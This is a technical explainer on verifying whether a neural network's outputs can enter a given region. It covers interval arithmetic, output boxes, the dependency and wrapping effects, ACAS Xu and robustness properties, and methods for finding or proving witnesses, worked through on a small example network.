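# Checking whether a neural network's outputs can enter a given region, with interval and box methods

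## The question and its possible answers

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about a trained network for every input in some set, not just the inputs that were tested. Much of the field is concerned with whether a network can produce an output in a certain region when each input may vary within a given range. An engineer may hope the answer is no because the region contains a dangerous command, or yes because it contains a result the network should be able to produce.

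Testing can show that an output enters the region, but it can't show that no output does, because even a narrow range of inputs contains infinitely many values. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) discuss an aircraft collision avoidance system whose certification had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. They considered this insufficient to show that a neural network version has no faults between the tested points. Ruling out such faults requires calculating with whole ranges of inputs at once. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network's calculation with a lower and an upper bound, producing a box that contains all the possible outputs.

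### Networks, boxes and regions

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, without loops. Each layer takes a vector z and outputs σ(Wz + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases, and σ is an activation function applied to each coordinate. Verification happens after training, when the weights and biases are fixed. In most of this literature, σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

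The whole network computes a function f. The input box X is the set of allowed inputs, given by a lower and an upper bound for each input coordinate. The reachable set f(X) is the set of all outputs f(x) for x in X. The region U is a set of outputs that the network either must avoid (a forbidden region) or should be able to reach (a target). The question is whether the intersection of f(X) and U is empty.

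Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, pose the problem in this form, asking for either a proof that the intersection is empty or an x in X with f(x) in U. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, instead ask whether every input in X leads to an output in a permitted set. This is the same question if U is everything outside the permitted set.

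### A classifier that should not change its mind

A network that sorts images into ten classes has ten outputs, one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Even when it correctly labels a photograph "cat", changes too small for a person to notice can flip the label, so one would like to know that no small change to this photograph does. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. These inputs form a box centred at x, with sides of length 2δ.

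The label is safe as long as "cat" scores strictly higher than every other class, so U consists of the outputs in which at least one of the other nine classes scores at least as high as "cat". For a single rival class, this condition is one linear inequality, and the outputs that satisfy it form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. U is the union of nine such half-spaces. Since f(X) avoids U exactly when it avoids all nine, one can replace the original question with nine simpler ones, each about a single half-space.

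Research tools take the problem in this form. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a yearly contest in which every specification describes the counterexamples, so a robustness specification states that some other class wins. One benchmark lets every pixel value of a small colour photograph change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

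### A rule for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft in a family of airborne collision avoidance systems, and it has its own standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu*. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. According to Katz and colleagues, development had centred on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics, and engineers explored neural networks as a smaller substitute. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) aims to shrink the table itself. Verification researchers usually use "ACAS Xu" to mean an early prototype of the neural network substitute, an array of 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

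Seven quantities describe an encounter. In the prototype, the time until loss of vertical separation takes only nine values and the previous advisory only five, and each of the 45 combinations has its own network. The other five quantities are the inputs to each network: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers and outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the prototype selects the advisory with the lowest score.

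Katz and colleagues proposed ten properties that such networks should have. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly opposite). One's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. The heading cannot exceed π, and the widest boxes among the ten properties cap both speeds at 1,200, so all five inputs have lower and upper bounds. In this box the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The forbidden region U therefore consists of the outputs where the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four. All four inequalities must hold, so U is an intersection of half-spaces, whereas for robustness it was a union.

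The remaining properties are variations. Property 1 caps the score for "clear of conflict" at 1500 when the intruder is distant and slow, so its forbidden region is a single half-space. Property 7 forbids both strong turns when the vertical separation is large, so its forbidden region is a union of two intersections of half-spaces, one for each turn. Property 6 leaves out the middle of one input's range, so it needs two input boxes and a separate check for each.

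Proving these properties does not prove that aircraft will not collide. Each property concerns one network at one moment, but an aircraft follows a series of advisories, each of which changes the geometry for the next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the prototype in this closed loop and found its neural network compression unsafe. The prototype is still used as a test problem for the single-network question, including in the 2026 competition, which had 186 combinations of network and property and allowed 116 seconds for each.

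### What proves avoidance and what proves reachability

Katz and colleagues showed that the exact question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Most methods start by computing an enclosure instead of f(X) itself. An enclosure is a set E that certainly contains f(X) and usually contains other points too. In *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018) state the lemma that if E and U have no point in common, then f(X) and U have none either, because f(X) is part of E. This lemma makes an enclosure useful even when we don't know how much larger E is than f(X).

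The converse fails. When E and U overlap, the shared points may be outputs that the network really produces, or they may belong to the excess. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give a toy network that computes a steering angle, which must stay below 20. Interval arithmetic yields an output range from 0 to 22. The true range is 6 to 16, so the network respects the limit with room to spare, and yet the enclosure runs past it. From the enclosure alone nobody could tell this network from one that does steer at 21. (There is an exception at the far end: if E lies wholly inside U, then every input reaches U.)

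Proving that U is reachable takes much less, only a single input x in X with f(x) in U. Anyone can check such an input by running the network once, without trusting the procedure that found it. But a failed search for one does not prove that U is unreachable, however many points it tried. The rules of the competition reflect this difference. The organisers often do not know the right answer to a problem, and when tools disagree, they require the tool that claims a violation to produce a valid counterexample.

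All this holds for forbidden and target regions alike. What changes is which answer is the good news.

### Three verdicts, and two properties of methods

A method returns "avoided" if it proves that f(X) and U do not meet, "reached" if it finds an input in X whose output lies in U, and "unknown" if it does neither, because its enclosure overlaps U or it runs out of time. Liu and colleagues call these verdicts "holds", "violated" and "unknown". Solvers often return "unsat" for avoided and "sat" for reached, because they search for an input that satisfies the constraints defining a counterexample.

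Katz and colleagues got all three outcomes when they ran their solver, Reluplex, on the ACAS Xu networks. It proved avoidance for property 3 on all 42 networks they tested. It found an input that violates property 8, which requires a certain network to follow a "weak left" advisory with either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". It ran out of time on property 7. They also tested robustness around five arbitrary inputs. For one, Reluplex found a change of advisory within a distance of 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025.

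An answer of "unknown" means only that the attempt did not settle the question, and another method may still do so. Wang and colleagues later proved, within 4 hours, a property on which Reluplex had timed out after more than 5 days. When the answer is "reached", the network may not be at fault, because the region itself may be badly chosen. For example, property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it, but on reflection this seemed acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

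A method is sound if it never returns "avoided" when some input in X reaches U. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A method is complete if it always ends with a correct yes or no. Liu and colleagues' survey defines completeness a little differently, as never returning "unknown" and never reporting a false violation, and treats termination as a separate requirement. It also allows a sound but incomplete solver to return "violated" merely because its enclosure leaves the permitted set, even if the network's outputs do not. Under the stricter usage in this report, such a result counts as "unknown", and "reached" always requires an actual input in X that reaches U.

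Both terms apply to algorithms, and a program may lack the properties of the algorithm it implements. The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Despite that penalty, Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample.

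### An example network

The following network is small enough to solve by hand, which makes it a convenient yardstick for methods that have to work without the solution. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and all its biases are zero:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y1 = h1 + h2 and y2 = h1 − h2

The input box is the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. For example, the input (1, 0.5) gives h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.5, so the output is (2, 1).

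The square's two diagonals, where x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, divide it into four triangles, and neither ReLU switches inside any of them. In the right-hand triangle, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at least zero, so the ReLUs change nothing. The outputs are y1 = 2x1 and y2 = 2x2, which doubles the triangle and sends its corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2). In the top triangle, h2 is zero, so y1 and y2 are equal and the outputs fill the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2). In the bottom triangle, h1 is zero and the outputs fill the segment from (0, 0) to (2, −2). In the left-hand triangle, both hidden neurons are zero, so every input goes to (0, 0). The two segments and the point already belong to the doubled triangle, so that triangle is the reachable set.

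The reachable set is therefore the filled triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2). It consists of the points where 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 2 and −y1 ≤ y2 ≤ y1.

Four regions go with the network:

| Region | Definition | Reached? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | y1 ≥ 3.5 | no | y1 is never above 2 |
| B | y1 ≤ 0.5 and y2 ≥ 1 | no | y2 is never above y1 |
| C | y1 ≥ 1.8 | yes | the input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 0) |
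| D | y1 ≥ 2.5 | no | y1 is never above 2 |

A and D lie to the right of the triangle, A at a distance of 1.5 and D at 0.5. B lies above the triangle's sloping upper edge. The inputs that reach C all have x1 of at least 0.8 and take up about a twentieth of the square.

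## Computing an output box with interval arithmetic

The example network needed only four pieces on which no ReLU switches, but the number of such pieces can grow very quickly with the number of neurons. Interval arithmetic doesn't need these pieces. It starts from the bounds on the inputs and computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the outputs.

Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks. Rosalind Cicely Young published rules for calculating with ranges in 1931, and Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) developed such calculation into a general way to track errors in computer arithmetic. In 2018 several groups applied it to neural networks. Wang and colleagues used it in ReluVal, to their knowledge the first verifier to derive formal guarantees about a network's security from interval arithmetic. Work using a solver and piecewise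 constant approximations of the activation functions goes back to 2010, but Xiang and colleagues put its limit at 20 hidden neurons. Mirman and colleagues used interval bounds during training, as did Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), under the name interval bound propagation (IBP).

### The rules for one layer

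Suppose a neuron computes 2z1 − 3z2 + 1, where z1 lies between 0 and 1 and z2 between −1 and 2. Since z1 has a positive weight and z2 a negative one, the value is largest when z1 = 1 and z2 = −1, which gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. It is smallest when z1 = 0 and z2 = 2, which gives 0 − 6 + 1 = −5.

The general rule works the same way. Suppose an affine layer computes Wz + b and each input zj lies between lj and uj. Then neuron i has these bounds:

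lower bound = bi + (sum of wij·lj over weights wij ≥ 0) + (sum of wij·uj over weights wij < 0)

upper bound = bi + (sum of wij·uj over weights wij ≥ 0) + (sum of wij·lj over weights wij < 0)

Describing each interval by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2 shortens the calculation. An affine layer then turns c into Wc + b and r into |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. In the small example, the centres are 0.5 and 0.5 and the radii are 0.5 and 1.5. The new centre is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5 and the new radius is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so the interval again runs from −5 to 6.

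For a single affine layer, each of these bounds is exact, meaning that some point in the layer's input box attains it. The coordinates of a point in a box can vary independently, so they can all take their worst values at once.

Gowal and colleagues prefer the centre-and-radius form because it needs two matrix multiplications instead of four. They estimate that the whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes through the network. For a small classifier of handwritten digits on one GPU, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, and 2 minutes with a more elaborate bounding method by Wong and colleagues. Unlike exact methods, interval arithmetic takes the same amount of computation however wide the input box is and however many ReLUs can switch inside it.

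If an activation function σ never decreases, then σ(z) lies between σ(l) and σ(u) whenever z lies between l and u, so applying σ to both ends of the input interval gives the output interval. For example, ReLU turns [−5, 6] into [0, 6]. Tanh and the sigmoid function work the same way.

Some activation functions fall before they rise, so their values at the two ends of an interval may not bound their outputs. The function SiLU, which multiplies z by the sigmoid of z, has its minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28. On the interval from −2 to 0, its values at the ends are about −0.24 and 0, so bounds from the ends alone would miss every output between −0.28 and −0.24. One remedy is to also evaluate the function at any turning point inside the interval. Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, gives a rule that needs only bounds on the slope. If the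 midpoint of those bounds is at least zero, one treats the function as increasing, takes its values at the ends as output bounds, and moves both outward by the steepest possible descent times the width of the interval. The slope of SiLU between −2 and 0 is never below about −0.091, so both output bounds move by 0.18, to −0.42 and 0.18. These bounds are much wider than the true range, but they contain it. The rule also works for several layers at once, and for networks whose weights are known only to lie in intervals.

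### Why the box contains every output

Interval arithmetic computes an output box F(X) from the input box X. Soundness follows from inclusion monotonicity, which means that if a box Y lies inside X, then F(Y) lies inside F(X).

Shrinking a network's input box gives an output box that lies inside the original output box. In an affine layer, shrinking the input box raises some lower bounds lj or lowers some upper bounds uj. The formula for the lower bound of neuron i gives the lj positive weights and the uj negative ones, so either change raises the result or leaves it unchanged. By the same reasoning, the upper bound falls or stays the same. An increasing activation function preserves the order of these bounds, so the new box stays inside the original one after each layer, and therefore after any chain of layers.

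A single input x in X can be treated as a box of zero width. Interval arithmetic on this box is the same as ordinary arithmetic, so F({x}) contains only f(x). Since {x} lies inside X, inclusion monotonicity implies that f(x) is in F(X). This holds for every x in X, so F(X) contains the whole reachable set. Wang and colleagues give the proof in this form for ReLU networks. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so a computer has to round its bounds outward to keep the guarantee.

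Inclusion monotonicity also means that cutting X into smaller boxes never makes the bounds worse, because the output box of each piece lies inside the output box of X.

### The box of the example network

The example network's input box has centre (0, 0) and radii of 1. The first layer's weights are all 1 or −1, which makes both radii 2 before the ReLUs. The ReLUs then cut off the negative half of each interval, leaving a hidden box with centre (1, 1) and radii of 1. From this, the last layer produces an output box with centre (2, 0) and radii of 2.

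| Quantity | Computed interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h1 and h2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y1 = h1 + h2 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| y2 = h1 − h2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |

The computed output box is [0, 4] × [−2, 2], and the tightest bounding box is [0, 2] × [−2, 2]. Every interval in the table is exact except that of y1, which is twice as wide as it should be. For y1 to equal 4, both hidden neurons would have to equal 2. But h1 equals 2 only at the input (1, 1), where h2 is 0, and h2 equals 2 only at (1, −1), where h1 is 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent even though they share inputs, so it combines values that never occur together, which is called the dependency problem. The interval for y2 = h1 − h2 is still exact because its endpoints, 2 and −2, are reached at (1, 1) and (1, −1).

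The range computed for the steering network of Wang and colleagues, which ran to 22 although the outputs stop at 16, has the same fault. The network's inputs are a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5. Its hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and its output is the first minus the second. The bound of 22 comes from 27 − 5, but these two values cannot occur together, because 27 requires x = 6 and y = 5, while 5 requires x = 4 and y = 1. Written as a formula in the inputs, the output is x + 2y, and interval arithmetic applied to that formula gives the correct range of 6 to 16. Symbolic intervals use this observation by carrying such formulas through the layers.

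In the example network, the dependency problem makes the computed box overlap region A, where y1 ≥ 3.5, although the tightest bounding box stops well short of it. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. The small network in that paper keeps its label as long as y2 − y1 stays below zero, and the true maximum of y2 − y1 over the input box is −0.3. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.6, so the proof fails, although the tightest bounding box would have been enough to prove that the label stays the same.

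A bounding box cannot rule out region B (y1 ≤ 0.5 and y2 ≥ 1), for a different reason. Even the tightest bounding box contains the point (0.25, 1.5), which is in B, although the network never produces an output with y2 above y1. A box limits each output separately, so it cannot express a relation between them such as |y2| ≤ y1. Ruling out B requires an enclosure of another shape, a bound on a combination of the outputs, or a smaller input box.

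The reachable triangle has an area of 4, the tightest bounding box 8 and the computed box 16, so each loss doubles the area here.

### From layer to layer

The two losses are related, because a loss of shape in one layer can cause excess width in the next. In the hidden layer, the computed intervals for h1 and h2 are both exact. The pairs (h1, h2) that really occur fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), since h1 + h2 never exceeds 2. The hidden box is the full square, so half of it is excess. The last layer maps the square's extra corner, (2, 2), to the impossible output (4, 0), which makes the output box too wide.

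Each layer of a deep network distorts the box it receives, the calculation encloses the distorted set in a new box, and the next layer starts from that whole box, including the corners outside the distorted set. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers who study differential equations have long known this as the wrapping effect, which arises when a solver follows a set of possible states through time and encloses it in a new box at every step.

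Rotations show the effect most clearly. When a square with radius 1 is rotated by 45 degrees, its corners reach √2 along the axes, so its bounding box has radius √2. Rotating the original square by another 45 degrees would align it with the axes again, with radius 1, but interval arithmetic rotates the larger box instead and gives radius 2. After eight rotations, the true set is the original square again, while the computed box has radius 16.

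How large can the box become? Define the width of a box as the length of its longest side, and the infinity norm ‖W‖∞ of a matrix as the largest sum of absolute weights in any of its rows. The radii pass through a layer by multiplication with |W|, so an affine layer can widen a box by a factor of at most ‖W‖∞. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid function never widen an interval. For a network with L layers this gives

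width of the output box ≤ ‖WL‖∞ · … · ‖W1‖∞ · width of the input box.

Xiang and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with an extra factor for steeper activation functions, and note that it also limits the excess, since the excess is part of the width. The bound would fail with the Euclidean norm, because a row with the weights 1 and 1 doubles the width of a box but has a Euclidean norm of only √2. In the example network, both matrices have an infinity norm of 2 and the input box has a width of 2, so the bound is 8. The computed box has a width of 4, because the ReLUs removed half of each hidden interval.

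The product of norms describes the computed box, but the true outputs may spread much less. The difference is easiest to see in a network without activation functions, which amounts to one matrix. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightest bounding box of such a network has radii |WL···W1|r, whereas going layer by layer gives |WL|···|W1|r. The layer-by-layer method takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices rather than after, so contributions of opposite sign add up when they should cancel.

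Without the ReLUs, the example network computes y1 = 2x1 and y2 = 2x2. The input x2 does not affect y1 because it raises h1 by as much as it lowers h2. Interval arithmetic does not account for this cancellation, so both effects widen the computed range. It gives both outputs the range −4 to 4, twice as wide as the true range.

With two such layers, the computed box is always the tightest one only if no cancelling occurs. For each input and each output, all the paths between them through the hidden neurons must have the same sign, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its two weights. Networks without negative weights meet this condition, but few others do. Mao and colleagues show that, when no weight is zero, one can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of the d² entries in the combined matrix. For d = 100, that is 199 out of 10,000. With more layers, there are more paths between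 each input and output, and all of them must have the same sign.

This is why the excess tends to grow with depth. Krukowski and colleagues calculate the rate for random orthogonal matrices, which generalize rotations and reflections to many dimensions. In n dimensions, one such matrix widens a box by a factor of about √(2n/π), the typical sum of the absolute weights in a row. The product of k orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the tightest bounding box after k layers is about √(2n/π) times as wide as the input box. The box computed layer by layer widens by that factor at every layer. With 100 neurons per layer, the factor is about 8, so after five layers the tightest bounding box is about 8 times as wide as the input box, and the computed box is about 32,000 times as wide.

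Mao and colleagues reach a similar result for untrained, randomly initialized networks without activation functions. They define tightness as the radius of the tightest bounding box divided by that of the computed box, so 1 is perfect. In these networks, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

Neither result covers ReLUs, which slow the growth. A ReLU halves an interval centred on zero, as in the example network. But if each layer multiplies the radius by 8, the radius still grows by a factor of 4 per layer after the halving, so the growth remains exponential for weights of this kind.

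### How loose the boxes are after training

Training changes the weights, so the theorems about random matrices no longer apply directly. The excess is also hard to measure, because finding the tightest bounding box of a large ReLU network is intractable. Mao and colleagues get around this by considering input boxes so small that no ReLU switches inside them, which makes the network affine there. They find that training with interval bounds raises the tightness almost to 1. Training without them barely raises it, even with the usual method of training on deliberately misleading inputs. So a network trained without interval bounds probably keeps most of its initial looseness.

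Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals removed 85.67% of the error in the output bounds of plain interval arithmetic, leaving about one-seventh of it. They do not specify a network or box size for this figure, though both affect it strongly. The figure therefore shows that much of that error was avoidable in their tests, but not how wide the output bounds were.

Gowal and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1.8 million hidden neurons on misleading inputs, then let each pixel value of a 64-by-64 photograph change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. An attack that searched for harmful changes raised the error rate to 70%, so it failed on the other 30% of the photographs. They list no verified error rate for this network, which elsewhere in their results means that they could prove nothing beyond a trivial bound. This is a large gap between what the attack found and what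 they could prove, given how small the input box is. Loose boxes may not explain all of it, because the attack may have missed harmful changes to some of those 30%.

Networks trained with interval bounds behave differently. Gowal and colleagues tested interval arithmetic on such networks against a solver that needs far more computation. They allowed the solver 10 minutes per image, with a fallback method that needs less computation. The table gives the share of test images for which each method failed to prove that the label is correct and stays correct. The networks are convolutional classifiers, the largest with about 230,000 hidden neurons.

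| Images | Allowed change per pixel value | Interval arithmetic | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

On the digits, interval arithmetic proves nearly everything the solver proves. But these percentages are shares of images and do not show how wide the boxes are, since even a very loose box can give a proof.

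## Testing the box against the region, and proving that a region is reached

After interval arithmetic produces an output box, the next step is to test whether the box overlaps the region. If it does, one can try a sharper test, split the input box, or look for an input whose output lies in the region.

### Comparing the box with the region

Let the output box have the bounds li ≤ yi ≤ ui. If the region is also a box, with bounds ai ≤ yi ≤ bi, the two boxes share no point exactly when ui < ai or bi < li for at least one coordinate i, because a shared point would have to lie within both pairs of bounds in every coordinate. With n outputs, the test takes at most 2n comparisons. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) preferred boxes to zonotopes and polyhedra for a monitor that checks a network while it runs,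 partly because operations on boxes need little computation.

A box may extend to infinity on some sides, so all four regions of the example network count as boxes. In region A, for instance, y1 lies between 3.5 and infinity and y2 can take any value. The computed output box, [0, 4] × [−2, 2], overlaps all four regions, so the result of this test is "unknown" for each of them.

If the region is a half-space c·y ≤ d, the box misses it exactly when the smallest value of c·y over the box is greater than d. The signs of the coefficients determine which bounds to use, as they do for a neuron in an affine layer. The smallest value is c·m − |c|·r, where m is the box's centre and r is the vector of its radii, and computing it takes about 2n multiplications. The box misses a half-space of the form c·y ≥ d exactly when the largest value of c·y is less than d. For example, y1 + y2 is at most 4 + 2 =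 6 over the computed box, so the network avoids the half-space y1 + y2 ≥ 7.

A polytope is an intersection of half-spaces, written Ay ≤ b with one row of A for each inequality. Solving a linear program shows whether the polytope meets the box, by searching for a point y that satisfies both the inequalities and the box's bounds. This takes polynomial time but is much slower than the tests above, which matters when a method has to repeat it for thousands of smaller boxes.

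A faster option is to test the half-spaces one at a time. If the box misses any of them, it misses the polytope. This test is sound, but it can fail to detect that the box and polytope are disjoint. For example, the computed box meets both half-spaces of the wedge defined by y1 + y2 ≥ 5 and y1 − y2 ≥ 4, the first at (4, 2) and the second at (4, −2), so neither inequality rules out the wedge. But adding them gives 2·y1 ≥ 9, so y1 must be at least 4.5, and y1 is at most 4 in the box. Whenever a box and a polytope are disjoint, some nonnegative weighted sum of the polytope's inequalities proves it in this way. Solving the linear program amounts to finding those weights.

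For some polytopes, testing one inequality at a time gives the same answer as testing them all together. One example is the forbidden region of ACAS Xu property 3, where "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any other advisory. If any point in the output box satisfies one of the four inequalities, so does the corner with the lowest score for "clear of conflict" and the highest scores for the others. This corner therefore lies in the forbidden region whenever each half-space meets the box. Koller and colleagues also test one inequality at a time, in a version for zonotopes, which lets them check many subproblems together on a GPU.

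If the region is a union of sets, the box must miss all of them to prove avoidance. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's format allows unions of input sets and unions of output polytopes. With two input boxes and three polytopes, a proof of avoidance has to cover all six combinations, while a proof of reachability needs only one.

Sometimes the box and the region only touch. For example, the computed box and the half-space y1 ≥ 4 share only the side of the box where y1 = 4. Both sets are closed, meaning that they contain their boundaries, so they intersect and the test must return "unknown". If the region were y1 > 4, which leaves out its boundary, the same box would prove avoidance. Tests for closed regions therefore need strict inequalities.

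### Folding the region into the last layer

Every output in region B has y1 ≤ 0.5 and y2 ≥ 1, so y2 − y1 is at least 0.5 there. Over the computed output box, y2 − y1 ranges from −2 − 4 = −6 to 2 − 0 = 2, which does not exclude B. But inserting the formulas for the outputs before computing any bounds gives

y2 − y1 = (h1 − h2) − (h1 + h2) = −2·h2.

Since h2 lies between 0 and 2, y2 − y1 lies between −4 and 0. It never reaches 0.5, so the network's outputs cannot enter B, even though the output box overlaps B. Both calculations use the same hidden box and differ only in the order of operations.

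The step works for any linear inequality about the outputs. If the last layer computes y = Wh + b, then c·y = (Wᵀc)·h + c·b, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. One can therefore bound c·y directly from the hidden box. If r now holds the radii of that box, the resulting interval has radius |Wᵀc|·r. Computing the output box first gives the radius (|W|ᵀ|c|)·r, which is never smaller, because contributions of opposite sign no longer cancel. In the example the two radii are 2 and 4. Gowal and colleagues call the step eliding the last layer, and used it to get better bounds during training. It adds little work, since one can compute Wᵀc once and reuse it for every input box.

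The proof for B also needed the right combination of inequalities. B's two inequalities become h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5 and h1 − h2 ≥ 1, and the hidden box [0, 2] × [0, 2] contains points that satisfy each one separately. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2·h2 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible because h2 is at least 0 in the box. A linear program over the hidden box finds this contradiction automatically.

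In classification, the natural quantity to bound is the margin, which is a rival class's score minus the correct class's score. Suppose a hidden neuron h takes values between 0 and 2, the correct class "cat" scores 5h + 1, and its rival "dog" scores 4h. The computed intervals are [1, 11] for "cat" and [0, 8] for "dog". They overlap, so the output box does not prove that "cat" wins. But "dog" minus "cat" is −h − 1, which lies between −3 and −1, so "cat" always wins. For a classifier with ten classes, one replaces the last layer with nine rows, each containing a rival's weights minus the weights for "cat".

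Whether a margin of exactly zero counts as robust depends on the definition of robustness. Liu and colleagues require the correct class to score strictly higher than every other, so a tie is a violation, while the inequality that Gowal and colleagues verify allows ties. The difference can affect more than a few boundary points. If the outputs of the example network were class scores, y1 and y2 would tie on the top and left-hand triangles, which make up half of all inputs. The bounds −4 and 0 prove that y2 never exceeds y1, but they don't rule out ties.

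Folding helps only when terms cancel in the last layer. It does nothing for A and D, because nothing cancels in y1 = h1 + h2, so the computed upper bound of y1 stays at 4. These two regions need smaller input boxes or enclosures that keep track of the inputs.

### Finding an input that reaches the region

Region C contains the outputs with y1 ≥ 1.8. The input (1, 0) lies in the input box and gives the output (2, 0), so the network can reach region C. Such an input is called a witness, or a counterexample if the region is forbidden. When a tool submits a witness to the competition, the organisers ignore any output values in the file and run the network on the input themselves. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its bounds exactly but allow a small tolerance for rounding in the outputs.

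The simplest way to look for a witness is to try random inputs. About one input in twenty reaches C, so the probability that a hundred random inputs all miss it is only about 0.5%. Random inputs can be far less likely to succeed when each input has many coordinates. If each of 100 coordinates has to lie in the upper half of its range, a random input succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Gradient search uses the slope of the network to choose the next input to try. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual version, starts at some input, takes a step that moves the output towards the region, and returns to the nearest point in the input box if the step has left it. It repeats these steps many times, usually from several starting points. In the right-hand triangle of the example network, y1 = 2·x1, so the search moves right until it reaches C. But in the left-hand triangle, both hidden neurons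 and the gradient are zero. A search that starts inside that triangle never moves, although C is a short distance away in the same input box.

An enclosure can also suggest candidates. Koller and colleagues take the point of their enclosure that lies furthest in the direction of the region, find the corresponding input, and run the real network on it. A zonotope records this correspondence between outputs and inputs, but a plain output box does not. For the example network, a standard zonotope enclosure represents y1 as x1 plus a constant and some error terms, so searching for large y1 suggests x1 = 1. This gives the candidate (1, 0), where the network outputs y1 = 2. It is a witness for C but not for D, which requires y1 ≥ 2.5.

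Even a good search can miss a witness. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten "eight" that a small convolutional network still labelled correctly after the strongest change PGD could find, using 200 steps from each of 10 random starts. An exhaustive search found a change within the same size limit that made the network label the image "two".

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created such cases on purpose in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 networks with a total of 206 planted counterexamples that attacks fail to find. One part of the training objective makes the network choose a wrong label at each planted input, but only by a small margin, because larger margins made these inputs easier to find. The other part trains the network to resist the input changes that attacks have recently found. Afterwards, they removed every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could still find.

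Any proof of robustness for these problems must be wrong, even if many searches for a counterexample have failed. The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Zhou and colleagues also describe a case from the 2023 competition, in which Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved. No other tool had found a counterexample, so nothing contradicted these results at first. They later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

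### Proving that a whole box of inputs reaches the region

A witness shows that one input reaches the region, but interval arithmetic can show that every input in a small box does, if the computed output box lies entirely inside the region. For example, if x1 is between 0.95 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 0.05, then x1 + x2 lies in [0.95, 1.05] and x1 − x2 lies in [0.9, 1]. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and y1 lies in [1.85, 2.05]. This interval is wider than the true range, [1.9, 2], but all of it is above 1.8, so every input in the small box reaches region C.

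An engineer learns more from this than from a single witness. It shows that reaching the region does not depend on one exact combination of inputs, and it allows for small errors in them.

A box lies inside a polytope exactly when it lies inside each of the polytope's half-spaces. Unlike the disjointness test, the containment test is therefore exact when it checks the inequalities one at a time, and it needs no linear program. Containment in a union is harder to test, because a box may lie inside a union of two regions without lying inside either of them, as when each region covers half of the box. Testing the members separately is then sound but can miss a valid proof.

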